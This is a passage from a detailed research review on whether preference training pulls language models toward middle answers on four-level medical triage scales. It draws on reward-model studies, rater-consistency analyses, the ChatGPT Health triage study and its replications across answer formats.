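Together with pooled votes, this can make a model almost certain to give the middle answer even if that answer wins by only a modest margin. The next table shows the effect in the abdominal-pain example, using fitted Bradley–Terry scores and a starting model that gives the three answers equal probability.

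| | Routine | Urgent | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' own views | 35.0% | 25.0% | 40.0% |
| Trained model, $\beta = 1$ | 25.4% | 45.4% | 29.2% |
| Trained model, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.3% | 98.5% | 1.2% |

To prevent the collapse, Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the drift penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that the model gives each answer as often as the reward scores imply. In this example, their method would produce the row for $\beta = 1$. The compromise answer, "Urgent", would still come first, because the scores reflect average win rates instead of first choices.

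### A preference for familiar text

Some rewards sharpen a model's answers in a more literal sense. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people tend to favour text that sounds familiar, since it is easier to read and feels more truthful. They measure familiarity by the probability that a base model gives to the text, and write the reward, leaving out a noise term, as

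$$r(x,y) = \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + u(x,y)$$

where $u$ is the answer's real usefulness and $\alpha$ is the strength of the typicality bias. Putting this into the exact solution gives

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}\; e^{u(x,y)/\beta}$$

When answers are equally useful, their relative probabilities after training depend only on their probabilities before it, which training raises to a power above 1. If $\alpha = \beta$, the power is 2.

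If a model gives levels A to D probabilities of 5%, 25%, 40% and 30%, squaring and rescaling them produces about 1%, 20%, 51% and 29%. Level C gains only because it was already the most likely. If the starting probabilities are 2%, 8%, 35% and 55%, level D rises to 70%.

Even when C becomes more common, the average may not move toward the middle. In the first of these examples it rises from 2.95 to 3.07, because squaring removes more of the low answers than the high ones. If the patient was a true emergency, a study of average ratings would show a small improvement, while a study of each model's most common answer would show no change, because that answer is C both before and after.

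Zhang, Yu and colleagues looked for the bias in real data using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more familiar answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another, each with a standard error of about 0.07. In four other datasets, the preferred answer was also the more familiar one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. This second test is weaker because the pairs weren't matched for correctness, and better answers may simply be more familiar. GPT-4 supplied the judgments in one of the four datasets, so these results don't reflect only human preferences.

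One can't calculate the amount of sharpening by putting 0.57 directly into the formula, because the regression used the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word), while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If two answers are each 100 tokens long, a difference of 1 in the average is a difference of 100 in the total, so the equivalent weight on the total is 0.0057. The amount of sharpening therefore depends on $\beta$ and on the length of the answers.

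How familiar advice sounds also depends more on its wording than on its urgency. "Call an ambulance" is as much a stock phrase as "see your doctor in the next few days", so the typicality argument holds only if middle advice sounds more familiar as advice for the patient in question.

Finished models can concentrate their answers too heavily on one option. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), more than 94% of calls returned the same option on prompts where the answers should have been evenly spread. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that such collapse is not guaranteed, and that some models give answers more varied than the target.

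### When larger mistakes cost more

A middle answer is rarely far wrong, so a grader that penalises large mistakes heavily will reward it when the right level is uncertain. The best answer depends on how the penalty grows with the size of the mistake.

- Right-or-wrong scoring penalises every mistake equally, and the best answer is the likeliest level.
- Absolute error charges one point per level of distance, and the best answer is the median level.
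- Squared error charges one point for one level, four for two and nine for three, and the best answer is the level nearest the average.

The table applies these rules to five patients, given the probabilities that a well-informed judge would assign to levels A to D.

| Patient | A / B / C / D | Right or wrong | Absolute | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear emergency | 0 / 0 / 5 / 95% | D | D | D |
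| Probable emergency | 15 / 15 / 15 / 55% | D | D | C |
| Disputed | 0 / 35 / 25 / 40% | D | C | C |
| Probably trivial | 55 / 15 / 15 / 15% | A | A | B |
| Clearly trivial | 95 / 5 / 0 / 0% | A | A | A |

For the probable emergency, the expected squared error is 2.1 for answering D and 1.3 for answering C. A model trained to minimise squared error would therefore choose C for a patient who is more likely than not to need an ambulance. C would be the right level only 15% of the time, but choosing it would avoid the nine-point penalty for sending someone to the emergency department who could have stayed at home.

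These penalties treat over-triage and under-triage alike, which few clinicians would. Suppose instead that the penalty is proportional to the size of the error, but four times as large per level for under-triage as for over-triage. The best answer is then the first level at which the probabilities, added up from A, reach 80%. The disputed patient moves from C to D, and the probably trivial one moves from A to C. As in one-way caution, low cases move up and high cases don't move down.

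It is less clear that preference training contains such a penalty, because a comparison records a single loss whether an answer is disastrous or only slightly worse. Siththaranjan and colleagues contrast this with least-squares regression, which estimates the average value that raters place on an answer and so reflects how strong their preferences are. They show that the Borda count gives less weight to extreme values than regression does, at least when values are roughly normally distributed.

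Raters can still introduce the penalty. A contractor who can't tell whether abdominal pain is an emergency may choose C over D to avoid being badly wrong, and the comparison passes that choice on to the model. If every contractor reasons this way, C wins unanimously, so its win doesn't depend on pooling raters who disagree. Other parts of post-training can build in the penalty directly, for example through a rubric that gives partial credit for being one level off. A reward for exact matches with a known answer has the opposite effect, since it gives no credit for a near miss.

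### Clear, disputed and trivial cases

The mechanisms make different predictions for different patients, which gives researchers a way to tell them apart.

| Mechanism | Clear emergency | Disputed case | Trivial case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled disagreement | D, because raters agree | A level between the raters' views | A, unless many raters prefer a check-up |
| Sharpening by familiarity | The level that was already likeliest | The level that was already likeliest | The level that was already likeliest |
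| Penalty that grows with the error | D, if the model recognises it | Often a middle level | A, if the model recognises it |

If pooled disagreement causes the shift toward the middle, the shift should be larger the more raters disagree about a case, and disappear where they agree. Researchers could check this by having a panel rate the test cases separately and seeing whether the model's errors increase with the panel's disagreement. If sharpening is the cause, the effect should depend on the starting model instead. Where that model already favoured D, training should make D more common, however much the raters disagree.

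If a penalty on large errors leads a model to give middle answers, changing how errors are scored should change how often it gives them. If a developer trains two copies of a model, rewarding one only for exact matches and giving the other partial credit for near misses, the second should give more middle answers in doubtful cases. Both copies should answer clear cases the same way.

None of these mechanisms makes a model that already answers D to a textbook emergency switch to C. That would happen only if raters or graders preferred the milder advice even when the danger is obvious.

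## Whether raters and reward models prefer cautious wording

If raters reward answers that sound careful, a model might learn to sound careful and then to recommend the middle option because it looks careful. Early evidence suggests that raters do not reward careful wording. They were slightly less likely to choose answers that expressed doubt, and a reward model trained on choices like these gave such answers much lower scores.

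### Admitting doubt

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, studied phrases that express certainty ("I'm 100% certain it's...") or doubt ("I'm not sure, maybe it's..."). They asked nine models available in 2023, from the GPT, Llama 2 and Claude families, 284 multiple-choice questions. When prompts asked the models to state how sure they were or to reason step by step, 20% of the answers expressed certainty and 14% expressed doubt. The answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time, and those that expressed doubt were right 32% of the time.

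To find the source of this leaning, Zhou and colleagues examined four public preference datasets. Expressions of doubt appeared in 4.47% of the texts that raters chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%, so raters favored plain statements over expressions of either doubt or certainty.

These differences are small. Each comparison has one winner and one loser, so by these figures raters chose about 47% of the texts that expressed doubt. Accuracy may explain some of the gap. If doubtful answers are wrong more often, as they were in the multiple-choice test, a rater who cared only about correctness would reject more of them.

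The researchers then tested an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project, trained on those four datasets. They gave it questions such as "What is the capital of Palau?", each followed by only the opening phrase of a response, such as "I think it's", with no answer. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, certain ones 0.82 and doubtful ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain and doubtful openings means that the plain one would win 99.7% of comparisons, a far more lopsided result than the human choices.

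Leaving out the city removes accuracy as a factor, because no response is right or wrong. But it also makes the test artificial, because real replies don't stop before giving the answer. A reward model's scores for these fragments may not predict its scores for whole replies well.

The third comparison was between versions of the same models at different stages of training. OpenAI's original GPT-3 and a version trained on examples of good answers both expressed doubt more often than certainty, while the version trained with RLHF expressed certainty more often. Llama 2's base and chat versions differed in the same way, but the chat versions had gone through both imitation training and RLHF. The GPT-3 comparison is more informative because the change appeared only at the RLHF stage.

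So preference training seems to have made these models' wording more assertive. This evidence covers only English-language models from 2023 or earlier, and it doesn't establish how 2026 reward models treat admissions of doubt.

It can still be consistent with the complaints about long, hedging answers from InstructGPT and other early chat models, because people use "hedging" to mean several things. An answer that lists ten considerations, recommends a professional and never commits to a position is hedged in the everyday sense, even if every sentence is worded confidently.

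### Vague answers

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models favour vague text of this kind. They used 100 questions about research on language processing, 78 of them written by people. GPT-4o answered each question, then rewrote its answer to cover more topics in less detail. A second rewrite turned the vague version back into a concrete one of roughly the same length. The researchers compared only the two rewrites, so that any quirks introduced by rewriting would affect both.

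They illustrate the difference with a question about the benefits of exercise. The concrete answer explains that exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The vague answer mentions weight, body composition, health and well-being, and expresses no doubt. "I'm not sure, maybe it's Port Vila" expresses doubt but names a city that anyone can check. A reward model can therefore penalise doubt and favour vagueness without contradiction. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters penalise vague statements less because such statements are harder to prove wrong.

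Four open reward models, trained on the same preference data, scored the vague answer higher in about 61% of pairs. Their higher-scored answer differed from the human majority's choice in more than half of the pairs. Commercial models used as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also chose vague answers more often than people did.

The people compared with the reward models were three of the researchers, because the questions needed expert knowledge. They knew what the study was about, and experts may want more detail than most readers. This weakens the evidence for a gap between reward models and people in general, but it doesn't affect the 61% figure.

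Retraining reduced the reward models' preference for vague answers. The researchers took training pairs in which neither answer was vague, had GPT-4o make the rejected answer vaguer, and kept the chosen answer as the winner. After further training on 1,000 such pairs, the reward models chose the vague answer 29.8 percentage points less often (95% confidence interval 16.5 to 43.2), and their disagreement with the human labels fell by 22.7 points. Retraining that also addressed length and jargon cut the share of vague choices from 61% to 38.5% and lowered scores on a general test of reward models by only about 0.9%.

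The study didn't use the reward models to train a language model, so we can't tell from it how much of the preference for vagueness would reach the answers that users see.

A preference for vagueness is also different from a preference for the middle of a scale. A vague answer about chest pain might list possible causes and mention everything from rest to emergency care without recommending any of it. On a multiple-choice test, the model has to pick one letter, and C is just as specific as D. But a middle level, like vague text, is less likely to be badly wrong. Researchers could test whether reward models score middle levels higher for that reason by using the same rewriting method to change "go to the emergency department now" to "see a doctor tomorrow", while keeping the tone and the amount of detail the same.

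### Raters who contradict themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters often don't have stable preferences, although claims about what raters prefer assume that they do. In PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot answers out of 100, the researchers found 44 cases where the same person gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. One person scored a routine greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

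Another rater scored a chatbot's noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model twice, once at 87 and once at 54. Ghafouri and colleagues consider both scores defensible because the answer can be seen as balanced or evasive. This is a single case, chosen because the scores differed, but it shows how an answer that avoids taking a side can get a high score and a much lower one from the same rater.

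In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful it would be to answer various requests. For three pairs of requests with the same meaning but different wording, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points on a 100-point scale. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

The paper's abstract reports that filtering out the most inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moves average ratings by more than 13 points. The ratings move up, towards "more harmful". In the analysis itself, however, 13.19 points is the gap between the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half. If the two halves contributed equally to the average, dropping the less consistent half would raise it by only about 6.6 points.

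The measure of inconsistency is also rather loose. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within one theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random sets of their ratings. Someone who carefully distinguished mild requests from serious ones within a theme would also score as inconsistent.

Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters are more permissive, but careless answering could also explain their lower harm ratings. If most of the prompts deserve ratings above 50, a rater who sometimes answers at random will have a lower average than an attentive one. The two explanations differ for mild prompts, where leniency would lower the ratings and random answering would raise them. Only random answering would pull ratings toward the middle, and it would do so through noise rather than a preference for middle scores. The study uses 50 only as the cutoff between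 harmless and harmful, and doesn't analyse answers at the midpoint.

Noise of this kind could still help a model keep a lean it already has. Suppose 90% of attentive raters prefer D to C for some patient, but 30% of all raters choose at random. D's share of the votes falls to 78%, and its lead in fitted score falls from 2.20 points to 1.27. The drift penalty then preserves more of any earlier lean towards C. Ghafouri and colleagues say they don't yet know whether removing inconsistent raters produces better reward models. They also found that demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so developers can't easily screen for it in advance.

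### What developers ask for

Developers also write down how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's public Model Spec, for example, ranks its rules by how easily developers and users can override them. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the 2025 version made "Express uncertainty" a guideline, the weakest rank. A rule about providing information without giving regulated advice, such as medical or legal advice, ranked higher.

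The rule on regulated advice might affect triage. A model that avoids giving medical advice could refer a patient with a sore throat to a doctor, which would make its recommendations at level A more urgent. But the rule wouldn't lead it to recommend less urgent care at level D, so the model would become more cautious rather than compress its recommendations toward the middle.

OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announces a new structure built on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, and that OpenAI dropped most of the detailed guidance on style. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates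 Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage saying that the model may raise consequences a user has overlooked but should leave the decision to the user.

A model can follow all of this and still tell a patient to call an ambulance, since admitting uncertainty doesn't require a milder recommendation. The new text also came too late to shape the version of ChatGPT Health that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested. OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the text, according to *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技.

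Written rules influence preference data only if raters apply them. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes raters who stand in for the designers, raters who supply independent evidence, and raters who have some authority as representatives of the public. The instructions help determine which role raters play. A rule about admitting doubt can affect their choices if the developer asks which answer best fits company policy, but if they are asked only which answer they prefer, any dislike of doubt will show up in the data whatever the policy says.

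### Confident tone, moderate level

How cautiously advice is worded is separate from how strong an action it recommends. A model can tell a patient in danger to wait until tomorrow to see a doctor without expressing doubt. Training that targets only the wording may or may not change the recommended action.

In an invented example, raters have no preference between C and D for a certain patient, but they dislike doubtful wording, so a plain answer scores two points more than a doubtful one at either level. The table shows the exact solution for preference training, with $\beta = 1$, for two starting models.

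| Answer | Model 1 before | Model 1 after | Model 2 before | Model 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, plain | 25% | 44.0% | 40% | 70.5% |
| C, doubtful | 25% | 6.0% | 10% | 2.4% |
| D, plain | 25% | 44.0% | 10% | 17.6% |
| D, doubtful | 25% | 6.0% | 40% | 9.5% |

After training, Model 1 sounds much more confident but still recommends C half the time. Before training, Model 2 expressed doubt mainly when it recommended D ("it may be wise to go to the emergency department"). Training against doubt removes many of those answers, and C's share rises from 50% to 73%, although no rater preferred C. If Model 2 had expressed doubt mainly when it recommended C, the same training would have made D more common. A dislike of hedged wording can therefore make advice more moderate, but only if the starting model hedges its extreme recommendations more than its middle ones. Researchers could check this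 by counting expressions of doubt at each level of recommendation before preference training.

A single-letter test format can have a similar effect, because the model can't express uncertainty and may settle for a middle letter. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend giving human raters an "unsure" option because forced answers hide this uncertainty. The same option would be useful in a triage test. If many of the wrong Cs turned into "unsure", the model probably wasn't confident in C.

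Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the opening words of an AI's replies to hard questions about capital cities and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on answers with plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers whose openings claimed certainty. When the opening expressed doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

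## The ChatGPT Health triage study and its replication

Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 30 patient scenarios from 21 areas of medicine, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. Three physicians on the team used clinical guidelines to decide which triage levels were correct for each of the resulting 60 vignettes (short written cases). They accepted one level for 30 "clear" vignettes and either of two neighbouring levels for the other 30, the "edge" vignettes.

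The researchers then made 16 variants of every vignette. They varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced an obstacle to care such as poor insurance, and whether the vignette included a remark like "My friend said it's nothing serious". Between 9 and 11 January 2026 they entered all 960 messages into ChatGPT Health, each in a new conversation. The prompt asked for a short explanation, one letter from A to D and a confidence score, and required a letter even if the model would normally ask a question first.

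The table shows accuracy on the clear vignettes. ChatGPT Health got 35% of the non-urgent cases and 48% of the emergencies right.

| Correct level | Responses | Too low | Correct | Too high | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay at home | 128 | – | 45 | 83 | 35.2% |
| B, coming weeks | 128 | 8 | 119 | 1 | 93.0% |
| C, 24–48 hours | 160 | 2 | 123 | 35 | 76.9% |
| D, emergency | 64 | 33 | 31 | – | 48.4% |

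All 33 under-triaged emergencies received C. Most of the over-triaged non-urgent cases received B, and none received D. Accuracy forms an inverted U when plotted against urgency, which is the main reason Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect central tendency bias.

### Errors at the middle levels

A rater reluctant to use A and D should rarely give those levels to B and C cases by mistake, but ChatGPT Health did so regularly. Eight of its 9 errors at level B were As, and 35 of its 37 errors at level C were Ds. It answered D at least 66 times, slightly more than the 64 times D was correct, and A at most 55 times, although A was correct 128 times. So it was reluctant to keep patients at home but not, on the whole, to send them to the emergency department.

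Ramaswamy and colleagues' supplementary tables show that a few scenarios account for much of this. Sudden weakness on one side of the face (Bell's palsy), which can resemble a stroke, should have been rated C, but ChatGPT Health rated it D in 22 of 32 responses. An asthma attack should have been rated D, but ChatGPT Health rated it C in 28 of 32. Without the asthma scenario, it erred toward more urgent care 119 times and toward less urgent care 15 times. This looks more like a tendency toward caution, with a serious failure on the asthma scenario, than a general pull toward the middle.

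The non-urgent cases support the same conclusion. Adding findings raised accuracy at level A from 4.7% to 65.6%. For a patient with a sore throat, a negative strep test and a normal white cell count cut over-triage from 13 of 16 responses to none. Uncertainty, or caution in response to it, explains this change better than a fixed aversion to A, which would have persisted despite the extra information. The model chose A more often when it had grounds to rule out something worse.

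### Four vignettes, two conditions

The emergency figure comes from four vignettes covering two conditions, asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA). On 27 January, after the referees asked about this, the researchers tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. The table shows how often ChatGPT Health under-triaged each condition.

| Emergency | With findings | Symptoms only |
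|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Four textbook emergencies | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

The headline rate of 52% depends heavily on this selection. It would be 16% for DKA alone and 17% for all six conditions together. The 64 responses are also closer to four observations than to 64, because they came from 16 variants of each of four messages, and the details that varied (race, sex and obstacles to care) had no significant effect on the answers.

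In the asthma case, the patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. The fuller version added low blood oxygen, slightly raised carbon dioxide and a peak flow (how fast the patient can breathe out) at 62% of the patient's best. ChatGPT Health identified the carbon dioxide as a warning sign, then noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences. In the DKA case, it correctly identified the condition but called it "early" or "mild" and treated normal potassium and creatinine as reassuring.

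These explanations show that the model had noticed the relevant signs, so they don't fit a lack of information. The model also chose D for the symptoms-only DKA patient all 16 times and moved away from D only when it was given some normal results, which doesn't fit a general avoidance of D. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the model recognises classic presentations but fails when the danger lies in how the illness is likely to develop. This fault is narrower than central tendency bias and matches the data better.

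### Cases with two acceptable answers

Edge vignettes raise the scores of models that favor middle answers. Either C or D was correct in 24 of the 30, B or C in four, and A or B in two. A program that always answered C would be right on 38 of the 60 vignettes (63%). Always answering D would be right on 28, B on 14 and A on 10. A model that never used A or D but made no other mistakes would score 80%, so an overall score of about 80% doesn't rule out an aversion to extremes. This doesn't affect the inverted U, because Ramaswamy and colleagues calculated it from the clear vignettes alone.

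The study's best evidence for a pull toward the middle comes from ChatGPT Health's choices within the accepted ranges. Where C and D were both acceptable, it chose C 72.7% of the time. Across all edge vignettes, it chose the less urgent option 60.8% of the time, which leaves only about 13 less urgent choices among the 96 responses to the A-or-B and B-or-C vignettes. It therefore tended to avoid D when C was also acceptable, but to choose the more urgent option in the lower ranges.

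Choosing C over D was not an error, since the physicians considered both levels safe. A model that sends most worried patients to a doctor soon, and reserves the emergency department for clear danger, would make similar choices. And in 15 of the 64 responses to the B-or-C vignettes, which concerned blood in the urine and daily headaches, ChatGPT Health chose D, which is more urgent than either.

The remarks from friends or family, some falsely reassuring and others falsely alarming, also mattered most in edge cases. Psychologists call this influence anchoring. The recommendation differed from the model's baseline answer in 8 of 240 responses without a remark and 32 of 240 with one, about a 4.5-fold increase in the raw odds. The reported odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6) is larger because it compares responses to the same vignette.

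The abstract emphasises shifts toward less urgent care, but only 21 of the 40 changes went in that direction. In clear cases at levels C and D, the under-triage rate was 17.9% without a remark and 13.4% with one, a difference that could easily be chance. Anchoring made borderline answers less stable, but it doesn't explain why the model missed the clear emergencies.

### What the referees asked

In the *Peer Review File* published by *Nature Medicine*, the first referee blamed the central tendency bias on a shortage of extreme cases in the training data, and Ramaswamy and colleagues then added this explanation to their discussion. Neither they nor the referee examined the training data or tested the effect of preference training, which would have required an earlier version of the model.

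ChatGPT Health made no mistakes on stroke or anaphylaxis, which are at the extreme end of the triage scale. This weakens the explanation that it fails on extreme cases because data on them is scarce. Scarce data could still explain failures on early-stage emergencies, which may be rarer in medical writing than dramatic ones, but nobody has checked this for ChatGPT Health.

The first referee also objected that people in a real emergency are more likely to call an ambulance than to consult a chatbot. The authors replied by citing HealthBench, the benchmark that OpenAI developed alongside ChatGPT Health. It contains 5,000 conversations based on situations that 262 physicians listed, and emergency referral is one of its core themes. OpenAI was therefore measuring whether its models send people to emergency care when they should. If OpenAI also used such criteria as a training reward, the reward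 would presumably have discouraged under-triage.

Another referee asked whether the model's stated confidence predicted its mistakes. Its confidence averaged 79.3% for correct answers and 76.1% for wrong ones. Among responses to the same vignette, confidence had no clear link to correctness. The scores therefore can't show whether the model gave middle answers because it was unsure.

The same referee said that, with the textbook cases included, ChatGPT Health handled emergencies better than the paper had first implied. The referee also worried that forcing the model to answer with a letter might not represent real use, and suggested letting it answer freely and then assigning each answer to a triage level. Ramaswamy and colleagues listed the forced letter as a limitation but didn't run that test.

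### One asthma case, two formats

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, replicated the ChatGPT Health study on other models because ChatGPT Health wasn't available in their region. Their first study used 17 new scenarios that language models had written under a physician's direction. Five commercial models answered the scenarios under two conditions. In one, they followed the original study's rules and chose a letter for the triage level. In the other, they received an ordinary patient's message and replied freely, and two other language models then assigned each reply to a triage level. Average accuracy was 63.6% under the original rules and 70.1% with free replies.

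The researchers also took one asthma case that called for emergency care and changed only the answer format. The table shows how often each model recommended emergency care.

| Model | Forced letter | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

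Three of the models were accurate 0–24% of the time when they answered with a letter and 100% of the time when they answered in prose. Preference training can't explain this difference by itself, because each model had the same training both times. At most, training might have taught some models a habit that appears only when they choose from a list. The test covers only one case, and the two Claude models didn't have the problem.

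On the original study's symptoms-only DKA vignette, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care in all 8 variants without a remark from a friend or relative, but in only 1 of the 8 with one. GPT-5.2 recommended it in all 16. Anchoring on such a remark can therefore cause at least some models to under-triage even a clear emergency. This weakness is unrelated to a pull toward the middle of the scale.

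### The original vignettes in four formats

The second study used the original vignettes in their reference variant, a white man with no obstacle to care and no remark from anyone else. Six models answered each vignette in four formats:

- the original prompt, with its rules and forced letter;
- the original wording with the rules removed, answered in free text;
- a rewrite in a patient's own style, answered in free text;
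- the same rewrite, answered with a single letter.

The final rewrites kept every fact. A physician who hadn't seen the models' answers checked all 60 rewrites, and the researchers replaced eight that had changed the content or apparent urgency.

The next table shows how many responses recommended going to the emergency department immediately. A cell has two numbers when the two AI judges disagreed about the same answers. The under-triage rates are averages of the two judges' results.

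| Case | Original prompt | Original wording, free text | Rewrite, free text | Rewrite, letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DKA with findings | 12 of 12 | 6 of 6 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| DKA, symptoms only | 12 of 12 | 1 or 5 of 6 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma with findings | 12 of 12 | 5 or 6 of 6 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 of 12 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Emergency under-triage | 16.7% | 35.4% | 50.0% | 20.8% |
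| Accuracy, all 60 vignettes | 81.8% | 80.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% |

Answering in free text had led to correct triage of the asthma patient in the first study, but here it raised emergency under-triage from 17% to 50%. When the model answered the rewritten messages with a single letter, the rate was 21%.

Whenever the judges scored an answer below D, they scored it C. Fraile Navarro and colleagues read the answers and found that most of the advice was more urgent than C suggests. For the symptoms-only DKA patient, the advice was to check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or unavailable. For the symptoms-only asthma patient, it was to get care within hours at an urgent care clinic or an emergency department. The scale has no level for "today" between C ("24–48 hours") and D ("now"), and the judges, who were told to score the main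 recommendation and ignore the conditions attached to it, chose C.

By a keyword count, 60% of all the free-text answers to the rewritten messages made going to the emergency department depend on information the model didn't have, such as a blood glucose reading. About 37% included a question for the patient. A real user could reply and get a firmer recommendation, but the test ended after one answer.

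The researchers acknowledge that their experiment can't show whether the models gave the same advice in both formats and only the scoring changed, because each format produced new answers. A model that has to choose a letter may actually recommend more urgent care than it would in prose. The disagreements between the judges are better evidence of a scoring problem, since both judges read the same text. On the symptoms-only DKA case in its original wording, one judge found an emergency recommendation in 1 of 6 answers and the other in 5 of 6.

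The correct level is also open to dispute. A physician who checked a sample of the answers thought C was appropriate and safe in the two sampled answers to the symptoms-only asthma and DKA cases. This was one physician's opinion against that of three who had consulted guidelines. But the original researchers had created the symptoms-only versions by removing the findings and keeping the same correct level. Without the oxygen and peak-flow readings, there is less reason to choose D for the asthma patient. If C is right for that patient, some of the apparent pull toward the middle comes from an error in the reference standard.

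The lower error rate on the original prompt doesn't show that ChatGPT Health performed well. The researchers compare their 17% with ChatGPT Health's 25%, which is one wrong answer on the same four reference messages. But ChatGPT Health recommended D for the symptoms-only asthma patient in only one of the 16 variants, and that variant happened to be the reference message, so the comparison makes it look better than it was. On asthma with findings, the six models chose D in all 12 responses to the original prompt, whereas ChatGPT Health did so in 3 of 16. This may be partly because it ran on a smaller model, GPT-5 mini.

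If preference training generally made models avoid D, the six newer models would probably avoid it too, since commercial assistants normally go through some form of it. With the original prompt, they avoided D only for the symptoms-only asthma patient. These results cover only emergencies, so they don't show whether models avoid the other end of the scale.

### Why the two studies disagree

Natural conversation raised accuracy by 6.4 points in the first study and lowered it by 3.1 in the second. Fraile Navarro and colleagues now say that the first study doesn't support their earlier, broader claim that natural conversation rescues performance.

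The cases themselves differed. The new DKA patient had gone three days without insulin and was vomiting and breathing rapidly, while the original patient was only thirsty, mildly nauseated and urinating often. A model can easily tell the new patient to "go to the emergency department now", but it is more likely to give the original patient a conditional answer, which a judge may score as C.

The first study also changed more than the answer format. Its letter condition included a system prompt (background instructions to the model) that the natural condition lacked, and some of its patient messages left out measurements. The second study varied the wording and the format separately. Removing the rules from the original prompt hardly changed overall accuracy. Rewriting the message did not lower accuracy as long as the model answered with a letter. Accuracy fell clearly only when the message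 was written in a patient's style and the model answered in free text.

The researchers give most weight to the step in which a judge converts a prose answer into a letter. But both studies used judges for prose answers and read letter answers directly, so this step can't by itself explain why the results went in opposite directions. It could help explain the difference only if the original vignettes produced more same-day and conditional advice than the new ones.

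Instructions can also change the results without retraining. When the researchers told models to think like a frontline clinician and to separate how serious a condition is from how soon it needs care, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 90.0% on the rewritten messages, up from 74.2% in plain free text. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 80.8% to 66.7% with the same instruction. Each model went through the cases only once with this instruction, and the format also required a stated recommendation instead of open prose, so the instruction may not account for the whole change.

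### Inside three open models

In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) gave an earlier set of the rewritten messages to two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and to Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, three smaller models whose internal workings can be inspected. The table shows the two Gemma models' accuracy on the clear vignettes.

| Correct level | Vignettes | Gemma 4B, letter | Gemma 4B, free text | Gemma 12B, letter | Gemma 12B, free text |
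|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 12% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| B | 8 | 88% | 75% | 100% | 88% |
| C | 10 | 10% | 80% | 90% | 70% |
| D | 4 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 25% |

Both models did worst at the extremes when answering in free text, so requiring a letter answer can't be the only cause of an inverted U. The emergency results again depend on asthma and DKA, and judges may have scored same-day advice as C. That problem doesn't affect level A, where the larger model got only two of the eight home-care vignettes right in each format. The researchers didn't test base versions of these models, so the role of preference training is unknown here too.

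Requiring a letter answer lowered the smaller Gemma model's overall accuracy and raised the larger one's. The smaller model often chose B when C was correct. To test whether it favored the letter B itself, the researchers tried all 23 other ways of assigning the four letters to the four recommendations. The model tended to choose the same recommendation whichever letter it was given. The original order had somehow made its mistakes more frequent, since reassigning the letters raised its average accuracy from 55.0% to 69.8%, close to the 71.7% it reached in free text.

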